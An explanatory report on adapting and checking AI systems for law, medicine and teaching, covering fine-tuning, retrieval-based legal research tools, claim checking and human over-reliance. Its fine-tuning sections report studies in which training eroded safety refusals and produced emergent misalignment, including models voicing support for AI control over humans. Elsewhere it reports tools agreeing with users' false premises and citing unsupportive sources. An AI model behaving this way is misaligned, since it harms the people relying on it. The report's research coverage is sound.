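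The final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, experts and earlier experiments. A law firm that budgets only for the final run will badly underestimate the cost.

### Whether specialists beat general models

In 2024, training a general model on medical material usually didn't improve its answers to medical questions. Jeong and colleagues compared medical models with the general models they came from, using the prompt that suited each model best. On medical questions, the medical versions did better in 12.1% of comparisons, worse in 38.2%, and about the same in the rest. Those models are now obsolete, and newer medical models compare more favorably with their own base models.

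| Specialist | General model | Test | Specialist | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B (its base) | Medical exam | 87.7 | 74.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Medical exam | 87.7 | 92.6 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Qwen3-VL 4B | Medical exam | 69.1 | 76.8 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemini 3 Pro | Tissue images | 70.0 | 59.1 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemini 3 Pro | Eye images | 76.8 | 63.4 |
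| Thomson Large | Qwen3.5 (its base) | Average of ten legal tests | 78.4 | 73.3 |
| Thomson Large | Claude Opus 4.8 | Average of ten legal tests | 78.4 | 78.3 |

MedGemma 27B used extra computing at answer time to get its exam score, so training may not explain the whole gain over Gemma 3. The Thomson result is more convincing because the model beat its base model on all ten legal tests. However, the specialist models' developers chose the tests and produced all these figures.

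On written questions, a newer or larger general model can match or beat the specialist. In the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, a general model of the same size scored 7.7 points higher than the specialist on the medical exam. The investment research firm Sacra says in *Harvey Shifts To Workflow Moat* that by mid-2025 leading general models also beat an earlier fine-tuned Harvey model on Harvey's own benchmark. Chen and colleagues estimate that their training was equivalent to up to seven months of progress at the leading companies. Thomson has not automatically kept pace, and Anthropic has already released newer models than the one in the table.

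Specialist models have a more lasting advantage on material that general models are rarely trained on, such as tissue slides. They can also be small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The *MedGemma Technical Report* puts the computing cost of the 4-billion-weight model at one five-hundredth that of the most expensive model in its comparison.

Training a model on a sector's material sometimes mainly teaches it the expected style. LegalMidm's answers matched the wording of the reference answers much more closely than the best larger model's answers did (41.1 against 30.6), but an AI judge rated their quality almost the same (7.87 against 7.80). LegalMidm probably also learned some law, since its multiple-choice accuracy was clearly better (65% against 45%).

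Thomson Reuters also ran a blind comparison in which experts preferred the Thomson system to systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, especially on legal questions. But Thomson could search the company's legal databases while the others could search only the web, so this result is weak evidence of what the training achieved.

### Reusing an older clinical model

*Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to keep the benefit of clinical training when a new general model comes out. It used a new general model (Qwen3-30B), an old clinical model (MeLLaMA-13B) and the general model the clinical one was made from.

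The new model proposes its 20 likeliest next words or word parts. For each candidate $i$, the method adds the difference that clinical training made to the old model:

$$\text{score}(i) = \log p_{\text{new}}(i) + \log p_{\text{clinical}}(i) - \log p_{\text{old}}(i).$$

Suppose the new model gives "cardiac" a probability of 40% and "perfusion" (blood flow) 20%. If clinical training tripled the old model's probability for "perfusion" and left "cardiac" unchanged, the method triples 20 to 60, compares it with 40, and writes "perfusion". It made this choice in a plan for monitoring a patient with a forearm graft, where blood flow matters more than heart symptoms.

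The old clinical model was much worse than the new general one on its own. For example, on a test of whether a statement follows from a clinical note, the old model got 53.5% right and the new one 85.0%. The combination got 88.5% and beat the new model alone on 8 of 12 measures. Safety results were mixed. An AI grader rated 70.8% of treatment plans after procedures as free of risk, up from 63.3%, but the share for radiology summaries fell from 65.0% to 56.7%. With only about 100 cases per task, some of these differences may be due to chance.

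Clinical training had little effect on the probabilities of basic medical terms. It mostly raised the probabilities of phrases doctors use to record findings and decisions, so the method transfers clinical writing habits more than knowledge. The method also requires enough memory for three models, and a hospital would have to test it separately on each task.

### Unfamiliar facts and hallucination

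Fine-tuning a model on facts it couldn't already recall can make it worse at recalling the ones it could. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) sorted factual questions by whether a Google model could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of the two kinds.

The model learned the unknown facts slowly. When it trained only on those facts and stopped at the best point, it answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly. When training continued until it had learned them, accuracy fell to 25.8%. On questions it had reliably answered before training, accuracy fell from about 96% at the best stopping point to 56%, probably because the training taught the model to give answers its existing knowledge did not support. Training on facts the model sometimes got right worked best, giving 43.6% accuracy with almost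 no loss from longer training.

Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning. If those answers are "I don't know", the model learns to say so when it is unsure. A clinic could therefore ask the base model each training question several times, and either remove the questions it never gets right or change their answers to "I don't know".

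These experiments used short questions, so they don't show that continued pretraining on billions of words does the same damage. On factuality tests, Thomson's large version scored 2.5 points below its base model, and its small version scored 2.3 points above its base model.

### Harmless data and safety behaviour

Qi and colleagues (2023) took models that normally refuse dangerous requests and fine-tuned them on ordinary datasets of instructions and answers that were not intended to weaken safety. The share of harmful requests that a small Llama 2 model complied with still rose from 0.3% to about 16%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from around 5% to over 30%. Similarly, a clinic's chatbot fine-tuned on thousands of friendly booking messages might start answering questions about lethal doses.

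Peng and colleagues (2024) offer a partial explanation in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They made random changes of increasing size to the weights of several open models. Safety held nearly steady until the changes passed a certain size, then dropped sharply. Fine-tuning can push a model past that point, so a team that sees no damage after a little training cannot assume that more training will be safe.

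Snowdon, a version of Qwen3.5 that Chen and colleagues trained to have different values, is a newer example. Its political neutrality score rose from 51.5 to 85.3, but its score under adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, fell from 95.9 to 78.8, and its robustness score fell from 66.7 to 42.2. Thomson, which had further training, scored 93.4 and 60.3 on the same two measures, so most of the loss seems to be recoverable. Chen and colleagues describe coding as the only area of mild forgetting, although their table also shows these small remaining declines.

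### Bad medical advice and other subjects

In 2025, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models on conversations in which an assistant gave subtly harmful medical advice. They did the same with risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, for example by supporting AI control over humans. Up to 40% of their answers to open-ended questions expressed harmful aims or values.

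OpenAI researchers found the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) when they trained models on wrong advice about health, law and other subjects. They traced it partly to an internal signal associated with morally bad characters in text, which suggests that the model learns to act like someone who gives bad advice. When they mixed good and bad advice, the effect appeared only when at least about a quarter of the examples were wrong. About 120 good examples were enough to reverse it.

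A few outdated letters in a hospital's archive are therefore unlikely to cause this. The risk is greater if a faulty program generates the training answers, because it might make the same mistake in thousands of them.

### What to test again after training

The team should run each test below on both the trained model and its base model, with the best prompt for each and several runs per question. It should also run them on the newest general model it could use instead.

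- **Sector cases:** use cases that were not in the training data, and count severe errors and omissions separately.
- **Changes in wording:** repeat the perturbation tests, because training on one style of message can make a model worse at others.
- **Confidence:** measure calibration again and reset any threshold for abstaining, since the old one applied to a different model.
- **Facts outside the training set:** check that the model still knows what it knew before, and that it admits ignorance about invented drugs or cases.
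- **General abilities:** include long documents, calculation and instruction-following. MedGemma 27B scored 60.2 on a broad knowledge test where Gemma 3 scored 67.5.
- **Harmful requests:** try several hundred, including some that a patient or pupil might plausibly make. If the model refuses all of 300, its true failure rate is probably below 1%.
- **Unrelated open questions:** ask about money, relationships and power, and have a person read the answers.
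- **The training itself:** compare an early saved version of the model with the final one, and keep the earlier one if the extra training improved only the training score.

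## Making a model answer from a sector's sources

Training is an unreliable way to add facts, so a team that needs a model to use the current statute, guideline or syllabus can supply the text with each question. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an open-book exam. If a lawyer asks when a court decided an obscure case, a model working from memory may write a plausible year, while a system using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can look up the case and copy the year.

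The team prepares the documents in advance. For each question, the software searches them, selects passages, has the model write an answer, attaches citations and, in some products, checks the result. An error at one step often goes uncorrected in all the later ones.

### Preparing the documents

Documents are usually too long to search or paste whole, so software cuts them into passages and stores each one with an embedding. Carefully built systems also label each passage with details such as its date, its publisher and where it applies.

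Splitting a law into passages can separate a rule from its exception. Suppose one section of a housing law gives tenants ten days to reply and another excludes weekends. A system that finds only the first section will give the wrong deadline and cite a real law for it. The Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), a tool for searching legislation, reduces this risk by storing each provision with its definitions, cross-references and the headings above it (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Legal RAG*).

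Outdated text also causes errors. STARA reported that Michigan calculates unemployment benefits from a worker's weekly wage. That rule is still in Michigan's code, but it covers only claims for benefit years that began before October 2000. A hospital that keeps both the 2019 and 2026 versions of a guideline runs the same risk, because the older version may match the wording of a question better. The hospital should remove the older version or label it as replaced.

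False material can also enter a trusted collection. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of the invented cases to his ruling. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis at first included the invented case's full text and added links from it to other invented cases. Within days, both had replaced the text with an image.

Finally, the collection may lack the kind of document that contains the answer. In the tests by Afane and colleagues, STARA searched only statutes, so it missed rules that Utah, Oregon and Nevada had put in regulations or policy documents.

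### Searching and selecting passages

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It may fail when a tenant writes "kicked out" and the term in the law is "unlawful eviction". Embedding search can match the two because it compares meanings, but it can confuse ideas that only sound alike. When Magesh and colleagues asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term.

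Sometimes the software needs to analyse the problem before it can search well. One exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a claim over a fatal crash. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the question was really about negligence.

The software then chooses which results to give the model. The most similar passage may come from the wrong state or from a case that a higher court has overruled. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on searching cars as current law, citing *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned the rule.

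Filtering by date, place and legal status before ranking by similarity helps with this, but a filter can remove the right answer. STARA searched only provisions that contained certain words, to save computing time. Of the 69 laws it missed, 24 came from two questions about subjects that states describe in very different terms.

A team can test this part of the system without reading any of the model's answers. For each test question, the team's experts mark the passages that a correct answer needs, and the team counts how often all of those passages reach the model.

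### Writing and citing the answer

A model can misread the right passage even when it is in the prompt. When Magesh and colleagues tested Westlaw's tool, it gave an answer stating that the Supreme Court had established a rule about collateral in *Robers v. United States*, although the court had decided the opposite. In an answer about a case involving the online game *Second Life*, the tool presented the defendant company's announcement as the court's own view.

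In an answer on abortion law, Ask Practical Law AI wrongly applied the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. It cited three articles that all discuss that change, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model may follow its training instead of the retrieved text, and the old test probably appeared far more often than the new one in this model's training data.

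A model can cite sources as it writes, or software can search for matching sources afterwards. The second method may attach a source that had no part in producing the claim. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool added citations afterwards and did not cite cases that its own records marked as overruled. If so, a claim based on an overruled case reached the lawyer without a citation, which made the error harder to find.

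A working link is therefore little evidence that the source supports the answer. When asked for notable opinions written by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI linked to a real decision by another judge. The same kind of error reaches the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in 933 of the 2,203 court matters on a public tracker, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support.

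### When the collection has no answer

Search software ranks passages, so it nearly always returns something, even when nothing in the collection is relevant. The system then has to detect that its best match is not good enough.

Demir tested this with 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to choose which of five statements describes what the court decided in that case. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the right statement with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the correct choice.

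The six general language models still picked a statement in 38% to 86% of those questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and GPT-4o-mini worst. Demir ran the models with little or no reasoning, and more reasoning might have helped.

He also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong statement in 30% of the questions with no right option. But it also chose "none of these" in 26% of the questions that had a right option, while every general model did so in fewer than 8%. Compared with Gemini, Jev avoided about 128 wrong citations and caused at least 660 unnecessary searches, or roughly five searches for each wrong citation avoided. Most lawyers would probably accept that trade-off, given the harm a false citation can do them.

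The system made half as many wrong citations as Gemini alone when it accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed and sent the rest to a person. The second check is cheap. One decision model matched Gemini's accuracy on the original questions at about 1/55 of the cost.

A clinic can build a similar test from its own documents. It can take questions its system answers well, remove the passages that contain the answers, and count how often the system still gives a definite reply.

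### Commercial legal research tools

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial AI tools on 202 legal questions. They published their plan beforehand so that they could not choose questions to suit a conclusion. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions and Westlaw's tool on 33%. Both companies had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid hallucinations.

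Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on slightly more than one question in six, about the same rate as Lexis+ AI. But it gave either no usable answer or an answer without sources to 62% of the questions. Nearly half of its remaining answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

The tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could often work out what had caused a hallucination. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinations to which each cause contributed. Some hallucinations had several causes.

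| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed better sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly or misread the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis would have gained most from better search, and Westlaw from a model that read more accurately.

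These figures come from older products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* reports that both companies have since released new ones, Lexis Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw's CoCounsel in August 2025.

Afane and colleagues more recently tested Lexis and Westlaw tools on a narrower task, surveying the law of all fifty states on a topic. They asked the tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets its agency deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. They took the answer key from tables that government lawyers take six months to compile.

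| Tool | Right answers | Existing laws found | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

Westlaw's tool answered yes too often. For Alaska, it cited provisions on food stamps and child support that give the state no power to make the deduction. Lexis's tool missed most of the laws. It was also brittle. When the researchers asked 24 questions again, for three states at a time, it changed half of its answers and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

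Some of the researchers helped build STARA, which is a reason for caution about its lead. They also checked STARA's apparent errors by hand and found 135 cases where it was right and the government lawyers had missed a law. Counting these as correct raised its accuracy to 92%. They did not make the same correction for the other tools, though it would probably not have helped Westlaw much. On three questions where they checked every tool, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives were correct. At that rate, its overall accuracy would rise by at most 4 percentage points. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it.

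Because it is thorough, STARA takes about 50 minutes to survey fifty states on one question, while vendors of the commercial tools promise an answer in minutes.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* produced a more favourable result. In July 2025, it compared four products (Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT) with practising lawyers on 200 American legal research questions. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the products matched or beat the lawyers on accuracy. The market leaders were absent, according to *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

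Both results can be right, because a survey must find every relevant law, while an ordinary research question needs one good authority. Neither study shows how often a tenant or a small-town lawyer would get a wrong answer from the products on sale today.

### Eight systems and two bodies of law

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) examined the contents of each answer rather than only marking it right or wrong. They tested eight systems, each combining one of two search methods with one of four models. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code.

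The evaluation split each answer into claims, short statements that can be checked separately. It counted a claim as an error if the evidence contradicted or did not support it. This gives two error rates, the share of claims that are errors and the share of answers that contain at least one error.

| Search and model | GDPR, claims | GDPR, answers | Civil code, claims | Civil code, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
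| Keyword, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| Keyword, Mixtral 8x7B | 3.4% | 20.1% | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| Keyword, GPT-4 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| Keyword, GPT-5 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Embedding, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| Embedding, Mixtral 8x7B | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Embedding, GPT-4 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Embedding, GPT-5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% |

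The rates for answers run from 8% to 48%. They are much higher than the rates for claims because an answer contains many claims. If a share $c$ of claims is wrong, an answer has $m$ claims and errors are independent, the share of answers with an error is

$$1-(1-c)^m.$$

GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR, and 1.5% of those claims were wrong. The formula predicts that $1 - 0.985^{18}$, or about 24%, of answers would contain an error, and the measured figure was 20%. So a company could truthfully advertise that 98.5% of its system's statements are supported even though one in five answers contains an error.

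The formula predicts too many bad answers for weaker systems. It predicted errors in about 70% of the civil code answers from Llama with keyword search, but only 46% contained any. Llama's errors were concentrated in fewer answers, many of which contained two or three. GPT-5's errors were more scattered, and half of its faulty GDPR answers contained just one, which a reader is less likely to notice than three in the same answer.

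Answer length also affects the comparison. On the GDPR, claims from Mixtral with embedding search were three times as likely to be wrong as those from GPT-5 with keyword search, but Mixtral's answers were a third as long, so about as many of them contained errors. Short answers contain fewer mistakes but may leave out more of what the user needs, and neither the per-claim nor the per-answer error rate includes omissions.

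No search method was best for every model. GPT-5 did better with keyword search on both laws, and GPT-4 did better with embeddings. A team should therefore test the model and search method together.

**False premises.** One question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did. The main test had only 13 questions with false premises, so stronger evidence comes from a second set of 142 questions, which an outside legal expert wrote and six of the systems answered. On the GDPR, all six did worse on false premises than on other questions, with errors in 12% to 54% of answers, but only two did worse on false premises about the civil code.

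The commercial tools in the study by Magesh and colleagues were most accurate on questions with false premises. The difference may come from how plausible the premises were. One question asked for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached a solar panel.

**Types of user.** Das and colleagues found mixed results across types of user, although they conclude that systems generally hallucinated less on questions typical of legal experts than on those typical of officials or citizens. On the civil code, Llama with keyword search made an error in 26% of answers to experts' questions and 80% of answers to citizens' questions, while GPT-5 with keyword search made an error in 12% and 3% respectively. The citizens' questions were short and clear, for example about the age at which a child can consent to data processing. Real citizens leave out facts,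 so these results are weak evidence of how well the systems would serve them.

The researchers say the expert's questions confirmed their findings, but the ranking of the systems changed. GPT-5 with keyword search was the best system on the civil code, with errors in 8% of answers, but it made errors in 34% of answers to the expert's questions, the same as one of the Llama systems. GPT-4 with embedding search made errors in less than 9% of answers to those questions.

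The paper also gives separate rates for claims that the evidence contradicts. These are best ignored, because some are higher than the combined rates for contradicted and unsupported claims, which is impossible under the paper's definitions. An unsupported claim may also be true. Both collections consist of legislation, so the test could not detect reliance on an overruled case. All four models are old, and newer ones may do better.

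### The right statute in the prompt

Researchers can estimate how much better search could help by giving the model the right law directly. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, did this with 21 essay questions. A legally trained researcher picked the relevant statutes. Law faculty members marked the essays out of 100, and a law graduate checked every law and precedent mentioned in them. The table compares prompts with and without the statutes, all of which included sample answers to other questions.

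| Model | Wrong citations, no statutes | Wrong citations, with statutes | Mark, no statutes | Mark, with statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 30.8% | 22.8% | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 11.5% | 10.2% | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 17.6% | 5.1% | 30.4 | 37.1 |

Supplying the statutes reduced wrong citations for every model, but only Claude's marks rose by more than about a point. This may be because the markers complained roughly as often as before that the essays applied the law poorly to the facts, though they complained less often about missing or wrong statutes.

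GPT-4o's results also show that accurate citations don't guarantee a good answer. When it wasn't given the statutes, it had the lowest rate of wrong citations and the lowest mark, partly because it cited so little law.

Many of the remaining errors probably concerned precedents, which the researchers did not supply. Across all the essays, 67% of mentions of precedents were wrong, compared with 15% of mentions of laws. A legal team should therefore retrieve cases as well as statutes, or tell the model to cite only cases that appear in the prompt.

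Only one expert marked each subject, and all three models are out of date, so current models may apply the law much better.

### Retrieval in medicine

Retrieval can also make answers worse. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts evaluated each stage of a conventional medical RAG system. The system lowered the factual accuracy of responses by up to 6.0 percentage points and their completeness by up to 5.3 points, compared with the same models without retrieval.

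Answers that cited irrelevant passages tended to be less accurate, and answers that lacked supporting evidence, or did not cite it, tended to be less complete. These are correlations, so hard questions may have caused both the citation problems and the worse answers. But an irrelevant passage could also cause an error directly. If a doctor asks about a drug for a pregnant patient and the search finds a trial that excluded pregnant women, the model may report a dose from that trial that it would not otherwise have suggested.

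The researchers then made two changes. They had the system reason about the case before rewriting the search, using that reasoning, and they trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove unhelpful passages. They tested the improved system on exam questions, published case challenges and 2,019 past dermatology consultations. For 40 of the dermatology cases, clinicians compared the systems' answers without knowing which system had produced each one. The clinicians rated the improved system's three leading diagnoses somewhat higher, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

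The clinical tools that did well in NOHARM also use retrieval, but they are finished products, so their success does not show that a hospital would gain by adding a basic search to a general model. The hospital should run its test cases with and without retrieval, and look for correct answers that became wrong when the model was given the documents.

### Course material and checked solutions

An AI tutor that answers from the pupil's course materials can use the teacher's methods and terms. A source can be right for one class and wrong for another, much as a legal source may apply only in some states or countries. For example, a university chemistry text describes electrons in a way that would confuse a 14-year-old and might lose them marks in the school exam. Teachers should therefore label each document by course and year, and the tutor should search only the documents for the pupil's course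 and year.

For set exercises, the school can store a solution that a teacher has checked and link it to the exercise by number. This is safer than searching by similarity. If a pupil asks about 1/2 + 1/3 and the collection contains a solution for 1/2 + 1/4, a search might return that solution because the two texts are almost identical. The tutor might then tell the pupil, who correctly wrote 5/6, that the answer should be 3/4.

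Homework from outside the course has no stored solution, so the tutor can solve the problem several times and keep the most common answer, as Pardos and Bhandari did. If the answers differ, the tutor should tell the pupil that it isn't sure and suggest asking the teacher.

A model that has the full stored solution in its prompt may give the answer away too soon. A mistake in the teacher's solution could also reach every pupil who attempts the exercise, because models often follow a document that is wrong, as they did in the tests by Molfetta and colleagues.

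### Checking an answer claim by claim

Some systems check the finished answer before the user sees it. They split the answer into claims, find the best evidence for each, and decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. They can then delete a claim the evidence doesn't support, have the model rewrite it or mark it for a person to check.

Zeba and colleagues built a program that checks hospital summaries against patients' records without a language model, so the program itself cannot hallucinate. It breaks the summary and the record into short statements and compares them using a similarity measure and fixed rules for numbers, dates and negations. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, its precision was 0.89 and its recall was 0.82. Summaries average about 36 statements each, so many will still receive some wrong verdicts. Zeba and colleagues also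 cite CHECK, which compares answers with clinical databases and reduced hallucinations on questions about clinical trials from 31% to 0.3%. This suggests that checking can work very well when a database covers the subject.

Legal citations are harder to check. *Who Checks the Citations?* describes a test with 1,300 legal excerpts, most of them from real briefs, with errors planted in half. The errors included nonexistent cases, altered quotations, wrong page numbers and misstated decisions. GPT-5 found 58% of the errors from memory and 84% when it could search legal databases, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, was right about 76% of the passages it flagged but found only 63% of the errors.

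In everyday use, an even larger share of the flags would be false, because errors are rarer than in the test, where about a quarter of the citations were faulty. Given that share, Claude's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of the sound citations, if each flag concerned a single citation. If a law firm checked 1,000 citations and 20 were wrong, the checker would find about 13 errors and also flag about 60 sound citations, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. The firm's lawyers might soon start to ignore the flags.

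Many false alarms come from gaps in the available databases. Of the genuine citations in the test, 132 were missing from CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as errors, while GPT-5, which looked for other sources, flagged 25%. Free databases also often lack official page numbers, and GPT-5 caught only 53% of the incorrect page numbers. People who have no lawyer and cannot pay for Westlaw therefore get a less reliable check.

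A checker with perfect access would still approve some bad answers. If the system retrieved a repealed law, every claim in the answer may match that law, so the checker also needs each source's date, place and status. Splitting an answer into separate claims can also remove a condition. In the earlier example of an appeal against a federal agency, the checker may approve the general 30-day limit even though the exception applies.

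Claim checking also misses omissions, because it checks only the statements in the answer. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a tool that looks for missing facts as well as unsupported claims. A team can check for omissions by having software list the important facts in the source and look for each one in the answer. For a hospital summary, the source is the whole patient record, so this can catch a missing allergy. For a tenant's question, the software can check only the passages that the search found. If the search missed the section that excludes weekends from the deadline, an answer that omits this rule will still pass both checks.

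## Helping professionals, patients and students catch errors

Developers usually rely on readers to catch errors that automatic checks miss. They display a warning in the chat window that AI can make mistakes, and hospitals and law firms tell their staff to verify every answer. Researchers have tested how well people catch errors, often by deliberately giving them wrong answers.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

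Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting a right answer from the AI. A single accuracy score mixes the two errors. To separate them, researchers have each person answer a question alone, then show them the AI's answer and let them change their own. They measure how many of the people who started out wrong and got right advice switched, and how many of those who started out right and got wrong advice kept their answer. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

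Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how 46 physicians who work in dermatology responded to right and wrong AI advice. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer to each, with sources, from a retrieval system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They took right advice in 110 of the 171 cases where they needed it (64%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases (65%).

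Over-reliance could show up in only those 48 of the 736 decisions, because in the rest CORA was right or the physician was already wrong. Planting wrong answers gives researchers many more such cases from the same number of people.

The choice of denominator can make over-reliance look rare or common. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists were led into error by a wrong AI answer in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. But the AI's answer was right in most of those readings, so it could not have misled them. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) used a much broader measure for tutoring decisions, counting every wrong decision made when the AI was wrong, including those that people would have got wrong anyway. By that measure, tutors over-relied 66.0% of the time and lay people 75.5%.

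### Doctors given faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary resources. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

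Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some faulty ones scored 73.3%. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physician's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages understate the effect of a bad recommendation. Half of the recommendations in the faulty group were sound, and only about 70% of physicians in either group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the planted errors affected only the three faulty cases, scores on those cases fell by about 23 points. Physicians were still misled after taking the course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

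The trial also had no group without AI, so it shows only that bad advice is worse than good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

Experience helps professionals catch wrong AI suggestions, but even very experienced ones miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

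Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) changed their minds much less often. In 560 assessments of tumour samples, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times. But 38 of those switches replaced a right judgement with a wrong one, while 29 corrected a wrong one. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

### Patients with a chatbot

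Patients have to describe the problem as well as judge the answer. In the Oxford experiment by Bean and colleagues, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they worked alone, but people using them did so in under 34.5%. The transcripts help to show where the difference arose. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, so roughly 26 percentage points were lost while people were describing their symptoms, and at least another 34 when they decided what to put in their final answer.

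Over-reliance explains little of that second loss, since participants would have done better by copying everything the model suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their lists were shorter but only slightly more accurate.

People who used their normal methods, mostly internet search or their own knowledge, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used a model. People with a model were also no better at choosing what to do next, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The models on their own chose the right action in only 56.3% of cases, so even people who followed their advice exactly would often have done the wrong thing.

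A few participants handled the model well. Some steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes, and one held back a symptom and later used it to test the diagnosis.

Testing a chatbot on simulated patients is cheaper than testing it on people, but the results may not predict how well real people will do with it. Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores on the ten scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

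### Pupils and students

In Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), 177 college students and adult learners worked through introductory statistics problems with a chatbot that sometimes gave planted wrong answers. Although they had an online textbook, a search engine, a button for reporting errors and a small bonus for using it, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those who did not.

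Many learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, so they could miss errors when they knew little or had the wrong idea. Others assumed the chatbot knew better. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* calls the design quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may account for some of the gap in scores.

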